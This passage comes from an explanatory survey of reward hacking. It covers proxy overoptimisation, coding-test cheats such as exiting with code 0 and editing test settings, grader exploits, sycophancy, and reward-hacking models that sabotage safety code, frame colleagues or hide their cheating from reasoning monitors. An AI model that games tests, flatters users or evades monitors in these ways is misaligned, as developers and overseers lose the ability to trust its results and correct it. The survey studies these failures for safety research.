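Researchers can vary the amount of search with language models and measure the result each time, whereas hospital managers can't easily rerun their history with a weaker target. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold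 model.

They searched in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The other way was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The curves that fitted the gold score were

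R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 answers, and fall back to zero at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million. Few people would ever sample that many. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the original policy, but it also needs a larger divergence to do the same amount of good or harm. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise.

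The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's, which the researchers had not expected. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

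Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because with such errors the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors depend on true value, so that whatever makes the proxy overrate an answer also tends to make the answer worse. They also say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested.

Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on a summarisation task. Quality again fell when the policy moved too far, often before training had completed one pass through the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion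 parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derive an upper limit on performance from how much information the preference data contain, and their formula explains 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their measurements. The formula fit the results across model sizes, noise levels and two optimisation methods.

All three studies used a language model instead of people to measure the true outcome. They are good evidence about the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence about where it would peak for human judges, who make different mistakes.

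### When a proxy can't be hacked

In "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues ask whether a proxy could be safe however hard the planner searches. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

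J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π′) > J₂(π)

In other words, the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with no tie under either function. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank every pair of policies the same way, and a function is trivial if it gives every policy the same total reward.

Their first theorem applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning it includes some policy and every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable must be equivalent. A proxy is therefore safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does or gives them all the same value.

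A policy's visit counts are how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its total reward is the sum of each count multiplied by the matching reward, so each reward function has a direction of change in the counts that raises the total fastest. In two dimensions, if the directions for the true and proxy rewards differ by 10 degrees, about one in eighteen of the small changes that raise the proxy reward will lower the true reward. That fraction is zero only when the two directions are the same.

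The second theorem is more encouraging. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it with a condition missing from the original. For any finite set of policies whose visit counts don't all lie on one line, every reward function has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. For example, if three policies are truly worth 0, 1 and 2, a proxy might score them 0, 1 and 1. It gives the best two policies the same score, but never scores a worse policy above a better one.

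The extra condition rules out cases like a robot whose three policies differ only in how it divides its time between the dishes and the laundry. The policies' visit counts then lie on one line, and total reward changes at a constant rate along it. A proxy that gives two of the policies the same total reward must give all three the same, so every non-trivial proxy ranks them either in the right order or in reverse.

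The first theorem guarantees that the proxy puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, but it doesn't measure the harm. The difference between the two policies may be tiny, and the same policy may still be best under both the proxy and the true objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's 2026 theorem, by contrast, concerns catastrophic losses. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the first theorem still holds when only good policies are considered, meaning all those within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies.

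### Errors in the planner's model of the world

A planner with the right objective can still choose badly if it mispredicts the results of its actions. Suppose a courier's software searches thousands of routes on a map that wrongly shows a closed bridge as open. A random route seldom uses the bridge, so the map predicts most journeys well. But the route with the shortest predicted time may well use it, because the bridge appears to save twenty minutes. The search favors routes whose times the map underestimates, and the courier never tries routes that the map wrongly makes look too slow.

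*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats model exploitation in the same way as reward hacking. The reward function stays fixed, and J₁ and J₂ are now a policy's values in the real world and in the planner's model of it. The model is exploitable if J₁ and J₂ rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any policy set that contains an open set, every model is exploitable unless J₂ ranks the policies exactly as J₁ does or is the same for all of them. The proof for rewards doesn't carry over, because a policy's value isn't a linear function of the probabilities in the model. The new proof compares the directions in which small changes to a policy raise J₁ and J₂, and it works for both rewards and models.

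The conditions under which the theorem about finite sets holds for rewards don't guarantee the same result for models. In the paper's counterexample, every possible model ranks the three available policies in the same order, so no safe model can rank them differently. This case is hardly alarming, but nobody yet knows which conditions would guarantee the result for models.

For a planner that can tolerate small mistakes, the paper gives a more useful result. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. Let ε be the tolerance, so that the planner worries only if the model and the world disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction. With γ again as the weight on the next step's reward, the planner effectively looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. It is safe from such disagreements, whatever policies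 it searches, if this number is no greater than

H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

With a tolerance of 1, a model that is wrong by at most 1 percentage point is safe for 11 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate is safe for 101 steps. So the planner needs a model about a hundred times as accurate to look about ten times as far ahead. These are the longest horizons that are safe for every model with the same error, though a particular model may be safe for much longer.

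### When more search helps

Examining more positions can only help a chess program that uses them well, because the score for winning is exactly right and the rules determine the result of every move. When the scores or predicted results could be wrong, whether more search helps depends on how accurate the scores are for the highest-scoring options.

When a planner picks the highest-scoring option from a fixed pool, enlarging the pool can raise the winning score but never lower it. More search therefore helps as long as expected true value rises with the score over the whole range of scores the search reaches. This is always true with independent normal errors. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, expected true value peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls, so searching 100 options works better than searching 1,000.

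Checking ordinary options will seldom reveal where that peak is. Under either error, fewer than 2 options in 100 score above 3, so a planner that carefully evaluates 50 random options will probably find at most one of them. It would learn more by evaluating the highest-scoring options. This helps only if the evaluation is better than the metric, and an evaluator with a partial view may overrate the same options the metric does.

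The condition also applies only to a fixed pool. It doesn't cover cases where raising the score reduces something the metric leaves out, or where the planner's actions change how the score relates to value.

Search improves results more when the metric is better, as it did with Gao and colleagues' larger proxies. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models RLHF as increasing the probability of each answer according to its reward. He finds that this improves welfare when the objective is stable and the reward matches true quality, but can amplify the reward's errors when the reward doesn't match. A developer who doubles the computing power used for search without improving the reward model may therefore end up with a worse policy, even if the reward model is still as accurate on ordinary answers.

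## Tests, graders and ratings as objectives for language models

Developers now train and judge language models largely by software tests, scores from other language models, and user ratings. Each reflects only part of what the developers want, and researchers have measured failures in all three.

### Passing a test without doing the task

A coding test runs a program on inputs that the test's author chose and checks the output. It can't check inputs that its author left out, and it often can't detect how the program arrived at its output. A model can exploit these gaps, though Wang and colleagues note that people often assume rewards of this kind are hard to hack because a computer does the checking.

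Many test tools treat a run as a success if the program ends with exit code 0, so a program can pass without producing any output by quitting with that code before the first check. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, left this loophole and two others open in coding tasks they used to train models. A program could also return an object for which every comparison comes out true, or edit a settings file so that the test tool reported failures as passes.

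Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini (2025) built a benchmark, ImpossibleBench, to detect and count cheats like these. They altered the tests to contradict the written task, so a program that does what the task describes must fail, and every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat on tests. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* reports results that Gray Swan, an AI security company, published on 1 December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, the rate of exploiting the scoring was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan pays for its public assessments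 itself and keeps editorial control. This spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce test-cheating, though a low rate could also mean that a model recognises this sort of scenario and behaves better in it.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

A test can also fail a program that works. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the maintainers fixed it, then writes its own fix. The model passes if its fix passes hidden tests from the original fix. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

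OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

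OpenAI audited problems that its model tended to fail, so the 59.4 per cent rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

Higher scores partly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which release had introduced the parameter. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, and each could reproduce details of some original repairs or descriptions word for word.

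OpenAI stopped reporting this score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

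This time some tests were also too lenient. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the fault the engineers most often chose was that the tests covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. That leaves about a quarter of the benchmark where good work would tend to fail. A model that failed all of those tasks couldn't score above about 75 per cent, yet the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Some passes therefore probably came from lucky guesses, memory or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

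If a developer uses tests like these as rewards, training will encourage a model to guess hidden names and leave repairs incomplete. The audits covered public benchmarks, so they don't show how common such faults are in the tests companies use for training.

### One model with three time horizons

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

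METR defines cheating on its tasks as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

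| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how the model would have done on those tasks without cheating. Scoring a cheat as a failure assumes that an honest attempt would have failed, and scoring it as a success assumes that an honest attempt would have succeeded. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and doing so left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The same problem arises with jailed defendants, because courts can't observe how they would have behaved on bail.

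Even the lowest figure isn't a safe minimum. If the model took a short cut on tasks it could have solved, 11.3 hours is too low, but if METR missed some of the cheating, it is too high. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It fell back on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgment depends on those scores being less affected by cheating than METR's own. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it made no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

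METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because more dangerous tendencies would probably be easy to see too. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

### Grader models and their weaknesses

Tests can't check whether an essay is clear or whether advice is sensible, so developers often have another language model grade such answers using a rubric (a list of criteria) or written principles. The grader reads the answer and sometimes the reasoning behind it. Without tools, it can't observe whether a quoted source exists or whether the advice would work. As Wang and colleagues point out, a model trained on these scores learns to satisfy another model's approximation of human values, so it can exploit that model's biases.

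For years, graders have favoured longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a grader compares each answer with a reference answer. One GPT-4 model won 22.9 per cent of the comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3 per cent when asked to be detailed. A statistical correction for length narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6 per cent.

Correcting for length didn't stop other tricks. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues (2025) submitted the same fixed text in reply to every question. This text answered none of them, but it imitated the layout of the grader's instructions, and this confused the grader about what it was comparing. The fixed text achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5 per cent.

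A model can also find such weaknesses during ordinary training, without anyone searching for them as Zheng and colleagues did. Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model they were training on reasoning problems had stopped solving them. It wrote only short openings such as "Thought process:", and the grader marked these as correct even though the grader had been given the right answer. Other graders, including leading commercial models, often accepted the same openings, and sometimes a single punctuation mark. They largely fixed the problem by training a grader on examples of empty openings labelled as wrong.

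A model trained against a detailed rubric can still learn to write for the grader. When Zenan Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model against a large collection of rubrics, it learned to begin by praising the user's question and to add remarks about how good its own answer was. If a criterion rewards thoroughness, adding a sentence that claims the answer is thorough is much easier than writing a thorough answer. The researchers added a rubric that penalised this behaviour, but this approach only helps with tricks that somebody has already noticed.

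Researchers at OpenAI have tried to measure how much a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, a behavior they call reward-seeking. They train the model on synthetic documents that describe what the grader rewards, such as one way of writing a loop in code, then check whether the model's code changes. A change doesn't prove reward-seeking, because the model may have inferred that users also like that style.

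Developers also use grader models to catch cheating on tests. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) discusses Terminal-Wrench, a dataset of thousands of records of AI agents doing computer tasks. Some agents had been prompted to cheat. The table shows how many cheats the grader models caught when they were allowed to flag 5 per cent of honest runs by mistake.

| What the judge could read | Share of cheats caught |
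|---|---|
| Everything, including the prompt to cheat | 82% |
| The agent's reasoning and actions, without that prompt | 62% |
| The agent's actions only | 44% |

The middle row probably overstates detection a little. The dataset's makers had a language model rewrite the agents' reasoning to remove references to hacking, but Belenky and colleagues flagged about a third of the rewritten records because they still contained hints of the prompt. Their detector, a small model that runs on a laptop, caught 83 per cent of the cheats in the cleaned data, compared with 71 per cent for the judges. It also relied on the agents' reasoning, and a version trained without it caught only 23 per cent.

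Even the better rates are hard to use when cheating is rare. Suppose an agent cheats in 8 of 1,000 runs. A judge that catches 62 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest runs will flag about 5 cheating runs and 50 honest ones, so a developer who penalised every flagged run would mostly be penalising honest work.

Penalising suspicious reasoning can also make cheating harder to detect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a coding agent during training whenever a grader found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough training, the agent kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the grader missed most of the cheating. This is one reason METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training its models against their written reasoning.

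### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A user's rating records their reaction to an answer, usually within moments of reading it, but not whether the answer was true or what happened when they acted on it. Chatbot users have the same limitation as the evaluators with a partial view described earlier, but they also have feelings about what the chatbot tells them.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could tell that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

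OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

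An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer wins as long as signals of the second kind have less than a third of the total weight. Now suppose two changes each give such signals a weight of 0.2. Engineers who test either change alone will find that the frank answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. With both changes, the combined weight is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

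OpenAI's checks before release missed the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

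The A/B test was much weaker confirmation than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new reward signal. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their approval will produce flattery, which will then score as an improvement on a test that measures their approval. The expert testers had formed their doubts by using the model themselves, and OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention to those doubts.

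There is independent evidence that people approve of sycophancy. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, participants rated sycophantic answers as better in quality and placed more trust in the models that gave them. OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, because it reports no experiment that removed only that signal.

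OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, but it reflects users' views after they have had more time to find out whether the advice was good.

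### Whether cheating on tests spreads

So far the damage has been limited to the task itself, such as a program that doesn't work or an answer that flatters. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also behaves worse elsewhere.

Researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that had loopholes and came from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat, and in unrelated evaluations it also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its trainers' aims. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. This spread from a narrow training task is called emergent misalignment.

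The documents alone didn't raise the misalignment score, so the effect seems to have come from learning to cheat. Inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting, largely prevented the effect. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved much better elsewhere. A plausible explanation is that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and that permission to cheat weakens this association during training.

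Outsiders have neither the model nor Anthropic's training tasks, which is the main limit. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, therefore repeated the experiment with open models. As a control, they trained the same models in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The table gives the rates of misaligned behaviour for some of the models that learned to cheat.

| Model | How it learned about the cheats | All evaluations | Questions about alignment | Framing a colleague |
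|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 3.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 3.0% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 5.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 7.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 1.5% | 25% |

In the last evaluation, a model acting as a trading assistant can fabricate a rule violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Most of the increase came from this scenario, and two runs of the same model gave very different rates. The Olmo 7B models in the control group also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes the effect of cheating harder to isolate. Unlike Anthropic, Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone increased misalignment in two of their four models. They conclude that cheating can lead to severe misalignment but doesn't do so consistently.

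Jose and Stastny (2026) got clearer results in a later replication, *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, and ran each version of the training four or five times. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment about as low as in models that hadn't learned to cheat, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit.

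Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when someone argued against it, but what it said poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never read the documents.

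This study used one model and one set of tasks, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the behaviour was misaligned. Golechha and colleagues had to correct similar judging in their own replication, because the original evaluations sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misaligned. Such mistakes affect the absolute rates more than the comparison with a control group, if the judge makes them equally often in both groups.

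In 2026, laboratories disclosed several incidents in which AI agents acted outside the limits of a test or training run. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. It has since added evaluations for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

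## Whether a complete objective can be specified

The usual kind of reward function can't always express what people want. Developers who repair a test or a rubric each time a model exploits it may therefore never remove every exploit.

### Two gates and two padlocks

A night watchman locks an east gate and a west gate on every round, each with a red or a blue padlock. His employer wants the two padlocks to be different colours, so that a thief with one key can open only one gate, but she doesn't mind which gate gets which colour. She pays him separately for each gate, and each payment depends only on which gate it is and the colour of its padlock.

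Let a and b be the payments for red and blue at the east gate, and c and d the payments for red and blue at the west gate. The employer wants different colours at the two gates, so she needs a + d and b + c each to be larger than both a + c and b + d. But the two totals for different colours add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two totals for matching colours. So whatever she pays, at least one matching pair will earn him as much as, or more than, one of the pairs she wants.

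This example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which studies rewards that depend only on the latest step. In another of its examples, a robot may cross a grid in any direction as long as it always moves the same way, and no single-step reward expresses that task either. To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting tested, single-step rewards could express only some of these sets. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment.

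The employer can easily avoid this problem by making the payment for the second gate depend on the colour at the first, which amounts to including the first colour in the description of the state.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general version of this reply. They start from a person's preferences between histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and between gambles on histories. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four standard axioms require, roughly, that the person can compare any two gambles, that her preferences don't go round in circles, that mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison doesn't reverse it, and that some mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as good as one ranked between them. If her preferences satisfy these axioms, some function u gives every history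 a number, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. The reward for a step t after a history h can then be the change in u:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to u for the whole history, apart from a constant, so maximising their expected total respects her preferences.

A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. In its simplest form, without discounting, the axiom says that if a coin toss will decide between two histories, the person doesn't care which of them has an extra step added at the start. The watchman's employer does care, because if the extra step is a red padlock on the east gate, she wants it added to the history that continues with a blue padlock on the west gate, not the one that continues with another red padlock.

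Rewards that depend on histories may be hard to learn or calculate. Twenty choices between two padlocks already produce more than a million possible histories, and Abel and colleagues doubt that a machine could learn rewards on histories in general. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that an agent or observer with limited computing power might be unable to calculate such a reward, because it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

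### Fairness, risk and keeping options open

A single-step reward is always enough to make one particular policy come out best, provided that policy is a fixed rule with no randomness. The designer can give 1 point for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other, but she has to know already what the machine should do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly.

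Specifying a complete objective is much harder. Skalse and Abate prove that a single-step reward can combine several goals only as a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, it can't express the aim of doing as well as possible on the worst-performing goal, or of bringing one goal up to a minimum before working on another. It also can't express a preference for a guaranteed total of 5 over an even chance of 11 or 0, if that caution applies to totals generally. Skalse and Abate also consider tasks that depend on what an agent could do, such as always being able to return to where it started. Two agents might behave identically even though only one of them could have gone back.

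Rewards on histories can express caution about totals, because u can rise more slowly as the total grows. Other preferences conflict with the axioms. In a well-known example from decision theory, a parent with one ticket and two equally deserving children would rather toss a coin than give the ticket directly to either child. If u depends only on who gets the ticket, the value of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' values, so it can't be higher than both. The parent can reply that receiving a ticket after a fair toss is a different outcome from being handed it. That seems right, and it makes the preference consistent with the axioms, but the objective now has to describe how the parent chose who got the ticket.

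The limits on form are therefore mostly avoidable if somebody can supply a richer description. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. So a designer who doesn't know where the machine will operate may be unable to write the reward, even if she knows exactly what she wants.

### Separating goals from mistakes

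A designer could avoid writing the objective by having a machine infer it from what people do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest versions treat people's actions as optimal, or nearly optimal, for their goals. But people make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer their goals and their mistakes together.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function R and a method p for turning reward functions into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Take a woman who buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Each of these explanations predicts exactly what she does:

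| Her goal | Her method |
|---|---|
| To be richer | Overestimates small chances |
| 1 point for buying, 0 for not buying | Picks the action with the most points |
| −1 point for buying, 0 for not buying | Picks the action with the fewest points |
| None | Buys a ticket whatever her goals are |

A machine that accepted the second explanation would help her to buy tickets, while one that accepted the third would try to stop her. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. The problem remains even without the ambiguity that a partial view creates, since any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, given a suitable method of choosing actions. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result to show that whatever the machine does, some compatible reward function makes its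 loss at least half the worst possible loss.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a goal and a method. Any such program also determines the woman's behaviour, and a few more lines can turn a description of her behaviour into any of the last three explanations. These odd explanations are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation can also be reversed by adding almost no length. If she wants to be poorer, and acts as somebody with her biases would act to become richer, she still buys the ticket, so simplicity can't determine whether she wants more money or less.

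They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and a full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue for this conjecture but do not prove it, and all of these comparisons of length assume a reasonable programming language.

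Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2019 that a parallel argument would show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, although physicists seem to manage it. He suggested that the shortest description of a person's behaviour may well describe their goals and biases. If so, the sensible explanation needn't be longer than the odd ones. This weakens the conjecture but doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, which is still about as short as the sensible one.

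Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the machine some assumptions about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. The standard formula in RLHF also relies on one, that a person is more likely to choose an option with a higher total reward. This works well for random slips, but it treats a consistent mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an early attempt to learn a person's mistakes by first assuming that he is roughly rational, then adjusting that assumption to fit what he does.

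Language models have made this less of a practical obstacle, because they are trained on a great deal of what people say about one another's goals and mistakes. A model can easily infer that the woman with the lottery ticket wants to be richer. But she may just enjoy the draw on Friday nights, and people disagree about whether buying the ticket would then be a mistake.

### The length of a safe objective

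A designer who understood people's goals would still have to convey them to the agent. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much she would have to specify. In their model, the true reward r\* gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy r̂. The agent then learns how its environment works and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

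Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there, leaving the world much as it was. The primordial value, V̄, is the true reward people can expect from a highly capable agent that maximises a reward function containing no such information, even if it is the best function of that kind. They expect this to be much worse, since the agent would competently rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can lie anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case.

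The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) measures how much information the proxy reward r̂ contains about the true reward r\*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the designer sends the agent a fixed-length message, it must be at least I(r\*; r̂) bits long.

The last ingredient is attainability, which is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring about a given outcome. Averaging this over the possible environments gives the outcome's expected attainability. Let p be the highest expected attainability of any outcome. The main theorem assumes that:

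1. The agent avoids catastrophe, so its expected true reward is at least V†.
2. People's wishes are independent of what the agent is able to bring about.
3. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
4. Once the true reward is given, the proxy is independent of the environment.

It also assumes that V̄ is not negative. The proxy must then contain at least this much information:

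I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)), which grows as y falls towards zero.

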